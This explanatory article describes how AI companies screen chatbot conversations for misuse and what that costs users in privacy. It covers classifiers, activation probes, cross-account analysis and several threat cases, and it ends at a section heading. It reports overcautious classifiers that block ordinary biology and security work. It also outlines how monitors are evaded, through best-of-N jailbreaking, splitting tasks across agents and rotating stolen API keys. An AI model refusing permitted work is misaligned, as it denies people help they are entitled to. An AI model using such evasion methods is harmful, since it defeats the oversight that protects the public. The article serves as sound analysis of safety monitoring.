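# How AI companies monitor user conversations for misuse, and what it costs in privacy

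## What is monitored, why, and what users stand to lose

Misuse monitoring means checking what people write to an AI model, and what the model writes back, for attempts to cause harm. Software does most of the checking and people do the rest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all do this and disclose it in their terms. They look for fraud, threats, harassment, sexual images of children and much else. They give particular attention to biological weapons and cyberattacks, because one successful attack could harm a great many people.

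AI companies handle too much text for people to read it all, so software makes the first pass and safety staff mostly see what it flags. According to CTV News, OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models had passed one billion active users and two million businesses, and in late September the company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion users a week. In October, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google's app had reached a billion monthly users and that Google's programming interface was handling nearly 32 billion tokens (word fragments) a minute. At three quarters of a word per token, it would take about 100 million people, each reading 240 words a minute without a break, to keep up with that traffic.

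### One conversation, from prompt to police

Suppose a microbiology student revising for an exam asks ChatGPT how mutations in bird flu viruses change which animals they can infect. The next evening she asks how laboratories grow such viruses. Both are textbook questions. The fullest public account of what can happen to such questions is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence but also lists weapons development as a prohibited use.

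Her prompts and the model's outputs go to OpenAI's servers, and the conversation stays in her account until she deletes it. Keeping text after the model has answered is usually called retention. OpenAI also checks the text with automated tools, including classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as help with a pathogen. Its other tools include reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material.

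Usually nothing visible follows. If the tools detect a problem, the student will typically see a warning or get no answer, and she may be unable to share the chat, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. On Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in mid-2026, a biology, chemistry or cybersecurity question can go to an older model instead. The analyst firm Forrester, in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, repeats Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions. Because the total number of sessions is very large, that small share can still be many sessions, and most of the people in them are presumably students, nurses and programmers doing their ordinary work.

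The tools may also flag the conversation or the account for blocking, review or some other step. At OpenAI, a trained employee or contractor then reads the conversation. Reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, so a flag on the student's second question can also expose her first. They can dismiss the case, send it up for closer examination or find a violation.

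The reviewer should dismiss this case, and the student might never learn of it. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states that the company may notify people when it takes enforcement action against them, but doesn't mention notifying people whose chats a reviewer has read and cleared.

Suppose instead that the reviewer misjudges her. OpenAI can close her account, close any others she holds and try to stop her from opening new ones. She can appeal. OpenAI says it goes further and reports a user to the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It keeps its criteria for this flexible, reasoning that a dangerous user may never state the target, the means or the timing.

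### Why biology and hacking in particular

Most chatbot abuse hurts a limited number of people, but a contagious pathogen can keep spreading, and an attack on a hospital network or power grid can harm thousands. A company can therefore justify much more intrusion into users' privacy to stop one such case than to stop a spammer.

Expertise in both fields is dual-use. A vaccine researcher needs much of the same virology as someone planning a biological attack, and a security engineer looks for the same software flaws as a thief. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this overlap as a reason for closer monitoring of its most capable models, which the company calls covered models.

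A single request rarely shows what the person wants. Anthropic's example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. This is nearly invisible in any one message but obvious across the series. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that bad actors coordinate across accounts and disguise threats as routine research, which the student's questions also resemble. A company needs more of a person's history when a single message reveals less, and this need causes most of the conflict with privacy.

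Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" over a few months of 2026, from ordinary fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of them run with credentials stolen from business customers. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and a threat report in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. The threat report covered scams, cyberattacks and influence campaigns, so it supports monitoring for cyber misuse far better than monitoring for biological misuse. The case for monitoring biological misuse rests much more on how bad a single success could be.

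### Apps, business accounts and the API

The rules depend heavily on how a person reaches the model. Users of a consumer app, meaning the company's ordinary website or phone app, accept its terms themselves. Employers buy business products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise or Claude Enterprise, under a separate contract. Developers use an application programming interface (API) to let their own software send text to the model and receive answers. Someone typing into a shop's help window may be using a model through an API without knowing which company's model it is.

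| | Who accepts the terms | Training on the text | Safety monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | The user | Commonly yes, unless the user opts out | Always on |
| Business product | The employer | Not by default | On, under the customer's contract |
| API | The developer | Not by default | On, though some customers can have their text left out of the logs |

The privacy policies most people could look up cover only the top row. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the July 2026 version to the Free, Pro and Max plans, and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* excludes content the company handles for business customers. The administrators of a ChatGPT business account may also be able to see what employees write in it.

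By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days. The logs can include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Approved customers can get zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after it has processed a request. Automated tools still check each exchange under ZDR, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse regardless of the contract.

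Google's rules vary between its services. Google Cloud, which serves businesses, may log a customer's prompts when a classifier detects something suspicious, but logs everything for models it designates "Advanced AI". On the Gemini API for developers, Google keeps all prompts and outputs for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page. Whether the student's question is stored could therefore depend on a contract she has never seen.

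### Opting out of training does not stop monitoring

Companies have staff or contractors read conversations to improve the model, by judging its answers and suggesting better ones, and to enforce safety rules, by judging whether the user broke them. The privacy settings in consumer apps mostly govern review for improvement, so a user who has switched off training could easily miss that people may still read their chats for safety.

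According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, turning off the Keep Activity setting or using a temporary chat stops human reviewers from reading those chats to improve Google's services, unless the user sends feedback. But Google still uses the chats to protect itself, its users and the public, "including with help from human reviewers".

The same conclusion follows from how OpenAI's policy separates its purposes for using data. ChatGPT users can opt out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI lists preventing misuse as a separate purpose, "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms", and offers no opt-out setting for it. Temporary chats disappear within 30 days unless the company has to keep them for safety or legal reasons.

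Under its privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026, which ConductAtlas reproduces beside the older version, Anthropic will use flagged conversations "even if you opt-out" for model improvement, to get better at detecting harmful content, to enforce its policies or to advance safety research. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, had already noted this exception when Anthropic began to train on consumer chats by default. If a user has refused training but a classifier flags their harmless question, that question may still be used to train a safety model.

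Companies can also hide a user's identity more fully in review for improvement than in safety review. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, and Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says the company removes the link to the user's ID before any review for improvement. Safety review cannot stay anonymous throughout, because the company has to identify an account to ban it.

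### Four privacy costs

The most direct loss of privacy occurs when a reviewer opens a user's conversation, even if the reviewer takes no action. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and family quarrels, often in the same long conversation as the question that was flagged. Google advises users of its app not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. Anthropic says that its employees cannot open consumer chats by default, and that only designated safety staff may do so when the company needs to enforce its rules. How much privacy a user loses depends on who reads the conversation, how much of it they see and whether it is linked to the user's name.

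Stored records create another privacy risk because they can leak, and a court, the police or an opponent in a lawsuit can demand them. This can happen even if no reviewer has opened the chat and no one at the company has behaved badly. Deleting a chat doesn't always remove the record. If Google's reviewers have read a conversation, the company keeps it for up to three years even if the user deletes it. OpenAI may keep data from a banned account, or data under subpoena, after the user has asked for its removal. A company can also hand over records without receiving a demand. Anthropic's July 2026 policy, in the copy at ConductAtlas, allows disclosure to authorities if the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property.

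Users can also be wrongly suspected. OpenAI acknowledges that automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance", and gives this as its reason for having people check. An innocent user may be refused an answer, lose an account and the work stored in it, or be visited by the police. With 1.2 billion users a week, an error that affects one user in 100,000 affects 12,000 people.

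Finally, monitoring can deter people from asking questions, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This largely affects people whom no classifier ever flags. A student who has heard that questions about viruses can lead to a ban may decide not to ask one, or may ask a service with weaker safeguards. Logs don't contain the questions people decided not to ask, so this effect is much harder to measure than the other losses.

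There is some evidence of this from businesses, though. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5, even for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR), and reports that many of them, especially in regulated industries, then found the models difficult to use. The company worked with more than 100 customers on a system that stores the text in infrastructure they control, and in September 2026 it gave eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until that system was ready. ZDR is for organisations and developers, so a student on a consumer plan with the same worry can only limit what they type.

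## Automated screening of single exchanges

When the student asks how laboratories grow bird flu viruses, software checks her question before the model answers, then checks the answer as the model writes it. The software evaluates one exchange at a time (a prompt and the model's output), using the earlier part of the conversation as context.

### From prompt to decision

The software may check much more than the student typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that the checks on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 cover everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results, text from connected services and the app's memory of the user. An uploaded textbook chapter could therefore trigger a block on a harmless question about it.

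A classifier scores each exchange, and the system acts on any score above a threshold set by the company. Lowering the threshold raises both recall, the share of real misuse that the system flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. A vaccine researcher's question and an attacker's can get almost the same score, and then no threshold will separate them. Improving both rates at once requires a classifier that better distinguishes the two kinds of question.

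Anthropic deliberately sets its threshold on the cautious side. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a client's systems to find the weak points
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign use, such as debugging

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones, because a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Many of the false positives therefore result from a policy choice, which the company could reverse by accepting more risk.

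What happens after a block depends on the product. Anthropic's apps send a blocked biology or chemistry request to Claude Opus 5, and one about offensive hacking to the older Opus 4.8. The apps notify the user of the switch. If users turn off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or pick another model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on three models that the company released in July, describes a similar option to retry a prompt on a weaker model. OpenAI may also limit what an account can do once it reaches a set risk level.

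### Classifiers trained on written rules

The simplest screener is a classifier, a separate language model that reads the text and scores it. Training one takes many labelled examples, but few real conversations about building biological weapons exist. Anthropic's researchers therefore wrote a "constitution", a set of rules describing permitted and forbidden content. They had a language model generate examples of both kinds and trained classifiers on them.

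*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested this design on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, a large increase given that most conversations don't need the check.

An advantage of written rules is that the company can revise them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model while the company refined the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the revision that followed in August. Staff rewrote the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.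 They then checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests going to a weaker model fell by about 85%, though from a starting point where nearly all were blocked.

Anthropic's researchers reduced the computation needed for screening by putting a much lighter check in front of the text classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), this check was an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of the text. The researchers set every system they compared to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, then measured resistance to attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe and a small text classifier together could resist attacks better than the text classifier alone, using a hundredth of the computation.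 Resistance improved partly because the two make different mistakes, so one is more likely to catch what the other misses.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags as cyber-related to a trained language model, which scores it. The system combines the two results to determine whether to block. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

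### A topic filter in front of a reasoning model

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its second is a reasoning model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, that works through a policy step by step before giving a verdict. The first stage is a fast classifier that determines only whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the safety reasoner matches the output against a list of threat types and blocks high-risk answers.

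The student's question would very probably reach the second stage because it is clearly about biology. The safety reasoner should allow a textbook answer. If she then asked for help with a failing experiment on a respiratory virus, the reasoner might well block the answer, because OpenAI gives such troubleshooting as an example of the dual-use help it restricts.

OpenAI explained in a 2025 technical report that reasoning models take too much time and computing power to run on everything, so smaller classifiers select what the reasoning models assess. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation threw out the vast majority of examples without the object.

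If the filter costs *a* per exchange, the reasoning model costs *b*, and the filter passes a share *p* of exchanges to the reasoning model, the average cost per exchange is *a* + *pb*. As a hypothetical example, if the reasoning model costs 1,000 times as much as the filter and checks 2% of exchanges, the average cost is 21 times that of the filter. Having the reasoning model check every exchange would cost 1,000 times as much as the filter.

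The system's recall, the share of harmful exchanges it catches, is the product of the recall of its two stages. If the filter passes on 98% of harmful exchanges and the reasoning model identifies 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. The second stage can't recover exchanges the first misses, so engineers have good reason to make the first stage oversensitive. Its false alarms mostly just use computing time, because the second stage can still clear them.

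With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read activations in the two more capable models, Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then either resumes the answer or ends it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same design for the more powerful model the company released in September.

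### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers encode much of what the model has computed about the text so far, and a probe uses them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. The model has to compute *h* anyway in order to answer, so the extra arithmetic is tiny. The drawback is that activation patterns differ between models, and OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each one.

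In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI give an unusually full public account of such a system. The Iris Cyber Probe, which they presented in November, monitors the company's model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with Beam's 501 billion.

Iris compresses the activations at each token into a smaller set of features, uses them to update a running memory of the conversation, and converts that memory into a score. The memory helps because the same command can be maintenance or sabotage depending on what came before it. In one test conversation, a user presented the destruction of a billing database as a routine part of shutting down a system. Iris flagged both the request and the model's compliance, while a text monitor flagged neither.

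The training data consisted of 52,387 conversations, about half of them longer than 18,600 tokens. A language model divided each conversation into chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. It then labelled the chunks using a fixed set of policy questions, and left a chunk unlabelled if the possible answers led to different verdicts. This produced just over a million labelled chunks, of which 22% were harmful. Because the chunks are labelled separately, the probe can learn to flag a harmful request without also flagging the refusal that follows it.

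The researchers set the threshold so that Iris would flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set (data held back for tuning). On a separate test set, Iris caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model used as a text monitor with a written policy, caught 72.7% of harmful chunks at the same 5% setting.

This comparison favours Iris in one respect, because the probe was trained on a million labels produced by the same process that labelled the test, while Kimi K3 had no special training and made one attempt per chunk. The result shows that a specialised, low-compute probe can beat a general-purpose model on the long agent sessions the probe was trained for, but not that activations are better evidence than text.

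The researchers also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. They counted an attack as blocked if Iris flagged it by the end of the response, and by that measure the success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking system had received no feedback from Iris, so the test didn't measure how Iris would perform against an attacker that adapted to it.

Iris takes little computing power to run. With 64 simultaneous users and a dedicated extra graphics processor (GPU), it reduced Beam's output by 0.6%, but that headline figure doesn't account for the added hardware. The test system otherwise used four GPUs, so the fifth added a quarter to the hardware, and output per GPU fell by about 20%. When Iris shared the original four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing is probably better for a company short of GPUs.

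### What the error rates measure

The published figures come from different tests and count different things, so the table can't rank the companies.

| System | Test material | Harmful material caught | Harmless material stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 monitor, biology | Difficult cases chosen by OpenAI | 94.8% | Not reported alongside |
| GPT-5.6 monitor, cyber | Difficult cases chosen by OpenAI | 80.6% | Not reported alongside |
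| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards, biology | Outside test by SecureBio | 66.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, biology | Outside test by SecureBio | 82.9% | 4.7% |
| Iris, cyber | Long agent sessions | 93.1% of chunks | 5.44% of sessions |
| Iris, cyber | Single requests | 78.7% | 5.73% |
| Kimi K3, cyber | Single requests | 75.5% | 2.93% |

OpenAI built its test from borderline or plausibly dangerous cases in real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators, and synthetic examples. Specialists validated the cases. They are deliberately hard, so the monitor may well do better on cruder requests. But recall is weak evidence of a monitor's quality without a false-positive rate, because a system that blocked everything would score 100%.

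The breakdown suggests why cybersecurity is harder. In biology, the monitor caught 87.7% of cases from prompts and 89.7% from outputs, but 94.8% overall, so each check apparently caught some cases the other missed. In cybersecurity, the figures were 74.9%, 79.8% and 80.6%, so checking the prompt as well as the output added very little.

OpenAI's own biology test of GPT-5.6 Sol and an outside test gave very different results. OpenAI's monitor caught 94.8% of the company's own test cases. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the whole safeguarded system with BioTIER, which its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes as a set of benign, dual-use and high-risk biology questions. The system refused only 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two organisations defined harmful requests differently. A recall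 figure always depends on somebody's list of what counts as harmful, and OpenAI wrote the list for its own test.

The two BioTIER results also show that extra caution came with more refusals of harmless requests. From Sol to Astra, the share of designated requests refused rose by almost 17 points, while the share of harmless requests refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. These figures include refusals by the model itself and answers that other models judged to have no real substance, so they don't measure the external monitor alone.

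Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers on harmful examples from each category it intends to block. It reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning they caught so much that the test can no longer measure improvement. It also says they are more likely to trigger than the safeguards on Opus 5 and will continue to block some harmless work.

False-positive rates also depend heavily on what people are doing. At the same threshold, Iris flagged 5.44% of the harmless conversations in its main test, many of which were about security, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% of those sessions. The text monitor also made about half as many false alarms as Iris on single requests, though its recall was slightly lower. A company whose users mostly write ordinary software might reasonably prefer the text monitor if it could afford to run it on all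 traffic. The share of flagged conversations that are harmless also depends on how rare real misuse is.

### Biologists and security researchers

People are most likely to be blocked when their legitimate work resembles an attack. For example, Anthropic points out that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Since the August update, Fable 5 still sends virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to a weaker model, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The update helped clinicians, students and people with everyday health questions much more than it helped laboratories.

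The student might therefore get an answer about how flu viruses mutate but be switched to the weaker model, Opus 5, when she asks how to grow them. Opus 5 could probably answer a textbook question well, so the switch would matter little to her, but it would be a bigger problem for a virologist who needs the stronger model. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also bills customers who pay by use for biology requests that it blocks before answering. It says its false-positive rates are among the lowest in this category, but it still bills these customers for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake.

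Security researchers have a similar problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

Companies can block less legitimate work by distinguishing tasks more finely. For example, Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. This rule still blocks defenders who are checking software bought from someone else, because suppliers often don't provide the source code.

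### Fewer refusals in return for identity

A classifier cannot determine from the text alone whether a penetration tester has the client's permission. Vetted-access programmes address this by checking who the user is and what the work is for, then relaxing some of the blocks.

OpenAI's programme for security work, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer restrictions, and Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for more advanced research. Axios said Blue removes the system-level cyber guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* describes safeguards tailored to authorised defensive work. OpenAI's later results for Astra fit OpenAI's description better, since even with Blue access Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a test of advanced cyber tasks.

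Defenders with ordinary accounts can hardly use Astra for the work that Blue is meant to allow. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved building a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a flaw. With Blue, it completed 92%. On red-teaming tasks, which simulate attacks to test defences, Blue raised completion from 7.4% to 76.9%.

The Next Web lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations as conditions of Daybreak access. OpenAI restricts the work to systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. The account security requirement also protects other people, because a thief who took over a vetted account would get its permissions.

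OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations, so the student would need her university to take part. OpenAI checks the institution and the proposed use. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals more permissive biology safeguards on several models, and a Cyber Verification Program for security work.

Vetted users in these programmes give up some privacy in exchange for more accurate screening. They tell the company who they are and what sensitive work they do, and OpenAI says its programmes don't remove monitoring. This matters little to a company's security team, which already has a contract and a named contact. An independent researcher with a good reason to stay anonymous gives up much more, but without vetting, the model refuses much of their work.

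### Screening without storage or readers

Screening a single exchange needs very little access to personal information. The text is already on the provider's computers, because the model can't answer without it. Software can score the exchange, allow or block the answer, and then delete everything without any employee reading it. Automated checks can therefore continue under zero data retention (ZDR). Probes suit this arrangement especially well because they use numbers the model has already produced, so no second model has to receive the text.

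Automated screening of single exchanges can intrude on privacy less than any other form of misuse monitoring, because it can work without storing conversations that a hacker could steal or a court could demand. A false positive can still deny a user an answer.

A good screener is harder to develop without stored conversations. More than half of the conversations used to train Iris (27,994 of 52,387) were what Alfano and colleagues call deployment data, meaning records from systems in use. They found these records harder for the probe than their synthetic conversations, so a company that trained only on invented examples would probably get a less accurate screener. OpenAI also draws some of its test cases from real traffic. Anthropic sampled real traffic to measure how often Fable 5.1 blocks searches for vulnerabilities, but had a language model grade the samples and combined the results in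 a way intended to protect privacy. Even if a screener stores nothing about a user, its development may have depended on conversations the company stored from other users.

Deleting everything also makes mistakes harder to explain. OpenAI runs a related monitor on Astra that looks for an agent acting outside its user's instructions. The monitor covers even customers with ZDR, and the company says this means it can't always explain in detail why it paused or ended a conversation. A user wrongly blocked by a misuse classifier could also be left without a detailed explanation, and would have no record to show that the question was innocent.

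A screener that keeps no record of past exchanges cannot treat users according to their past behaviour. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it assesses as higher risk, which requires it to keep some information about them. It also needs records to find misuse that becomes visible only across many requests.

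## Analysis across conversations and accounts

Cross-conversation analysis means examining many requests, sessions or accounts together to find misuse. Software can compare a new request with earlier ones only if someone has stored them. OpenAI and Anthropic say they need this analysis for their most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) and Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

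### What a single exchange leaves out

Someone who wants to break into a company's network might ask for a list of its public servers in one session, an explanation of some login code in the next, and a script for copying a database in a third. A systems administrator could ask for all three. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a simpler example. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Only the wider pattern of clicks distinguishes the two.

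Sometimes the harm doesn't appear in the text. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a China-based studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each exchange looked like ordinary companion role-play, which other apps offer openly. The studio committed the fraud outside these exchanges, by advertising the service as fully human and charging users for messages.

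Attackers also spread their work over many accounts. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning and train their own models on it. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. One account can also serve many people. An account that produced a grant application for poxvirus research was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, so an analyst who treated it as one person would have misunderstood most of its activity.

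An API key works like a password for a customer's software, and the provider attributes every request made with the key to that customer, even if the key is stolen. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist collected exposed keys and rotated between them, so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. A classifier can still block a request that is plainly an attack, but to notice the theft, the provider has to know what the owner's traffic usually looks like. Request counts, times and network addresses might be enough for that, without the text of the requests.

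### From stored text to a case

The company first keeps prompts and outputs for a set period (30 days for Anthropic's covered models). It can combine them with account information, such as the email address, payment method and IP address. Anthropic uses such metadata to find accounts in the same proxy network, then tries to attribute the network to one organisation.

Software can group these records by account, which shows what one user has done over several weeks, or by time, which reveals bursts of activity. Grouping by topic brings together similar requests from people who may be unconnected.

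The groups are still far too long for staff to read. In early 2025 they were also too long for a language model to process at once, so Sumers and colleagues had a model summarise them in two stages, a method they call hierarchical summarisation. In the first stage, the model reduces each exchange, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens describing the user's intent and any real-world outcome. In the second, it writes a report on the overall pattern across hundreds of these summaries, usually from a single user. The report assigns a level of harm and cites the exchanges that support it.

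The level of harm determines which reports go to staff. A reviewer reads the report first and, if it seems to describe a violation, opens the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The user may then get a warning or a ban. When staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original text, they judged 96% of them accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues published no such figure for the reports on users, which involve more inference and so could more easily raise a mistaken suspicion.

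Anthropic built this system to monitor a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. Apart from the activity of known testers, the worst behaviour it found was a limited amount of advertising spam. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically described. Anthropic was already extending the method to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

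Such a system can leave the conversation out of its output. Anthropic now offers businesses a version called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which produces a "Safety Case" containing no prompts or responses (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). OpenAI is testing a comparable system, Private Safety Processing. In both systems, the text must still exist somewhere while the software analyses it.

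### Clio, and its two sets of rules

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described an earlier Anthropic system that groups conversations by topic across many users. The company used it both to study how people use Claude and to look for misuse. For research, it worked as follows:

1. A small language model read each conversation and extracted features, called facets, such as the language and the user's overall request. Its instructions told it to leave out names and other identifying details.
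2. A second model turned each description of a request into a list of 768 numbers, so that requests with similar meanings got similar lists.
3. A standard method called k-means sorted the lists into *k* clusters. It assigns each list to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. Clio discarded any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
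5. A larger model read a sample of descriptions from each remaining cluster and wrote a short title and summary, again leaving out private information.
6. Another model checked the summaries and removed any cluster that still revealed private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy of this process on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor scored text from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (could identify nobody). They accepted a score of 3, given to text that might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first summaries, the figure fell to about 1.5%, and no cluster summary scored 3 or below. The auditor was right on 98% of a separate set of 1,237 test examples.

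These results are good, but they don't cover a deliberate attack. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered medical details from up to 65% of the synthetic conversations they targeted. Anthropic, which has renamed the system Anthropic Insights, opened it to three outside research groups in 2026 and commissioned a privacy audit. The auditors couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider an attacker as capable as theirs.

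The research figures also don't apply to Clio's use for safety. When Anthropic looked for misuse, it left out the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check because it wanted to find particular accounts and act against them. A small number of authorised staff could trace the results back to those accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that Clio never analyses "any specific individual or customer's behavior". This describes the research use, but a user could easily take it to cover all uses of Clio.

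The safety version found misuse that screening single exchanges would have missed. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules individually, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were coordinated and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues said that Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on a cluster. They also kept the values of *k* secret, since an attacker could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

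Clustering is much less useful against a lone attacker. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't reliably find a single example of extreme misuse. Clio is therefore better suited to detecting spam than biological weapons work, where the threat may come from one person. Reports on individual users are more useful in such cases, but more intrusive.

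### An operation against roughly 50 organisations

The September threat report describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. The group targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies and companies in energy, health care and finance. It took students' personal data in bulk from an education-technology company, and names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

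The hackers worked in parallel streams, attempting intrusions, mapping foreign government networks, searching security products for unknown flaws, developing malware and collecting documents. A lead AI agent also split tasks among many other agents, so a single request might contain only a small piece of the plan. Some streams resembled legal security research when seen alone, and many of the documents were public.

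Shared tools, infrastructure and records connected the streams. The hackers saved target lists, stolen credentials, progress notes and standing instructions, then reused them in later sessions. Anyone who reviewed several sessions together would have seen that they belonged to the same campaign.

The targets also linked two streams of the group's work. In one, the group developed working exploits for several families of network and security appliances. In the other, it tried to break into government organisations through those same appliances. On its own, the first stream could pass for product research.

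Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity. It doesn't explain how it first noticed the group, and a classifier could have flagged some of the requests individually, such as commands for a live intrusion. The case therefore shows that stored history helps connect the parts of an operation, but it's weaker evidence that Anthropic needed that history to discover this one.

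Other cases suggest a similar division of labour. In May 2026 a classifier blocked one grant application for research on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to AI models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a 2025 operation against roughly 30 targets. The company also detected that activity first and then investigated how far it extended. Stored history probably helps most at this second stage, which is still important because a company that bans only the account it first noticed may leave the rest of the operation running.

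### Everyone's records, and what they reveal together

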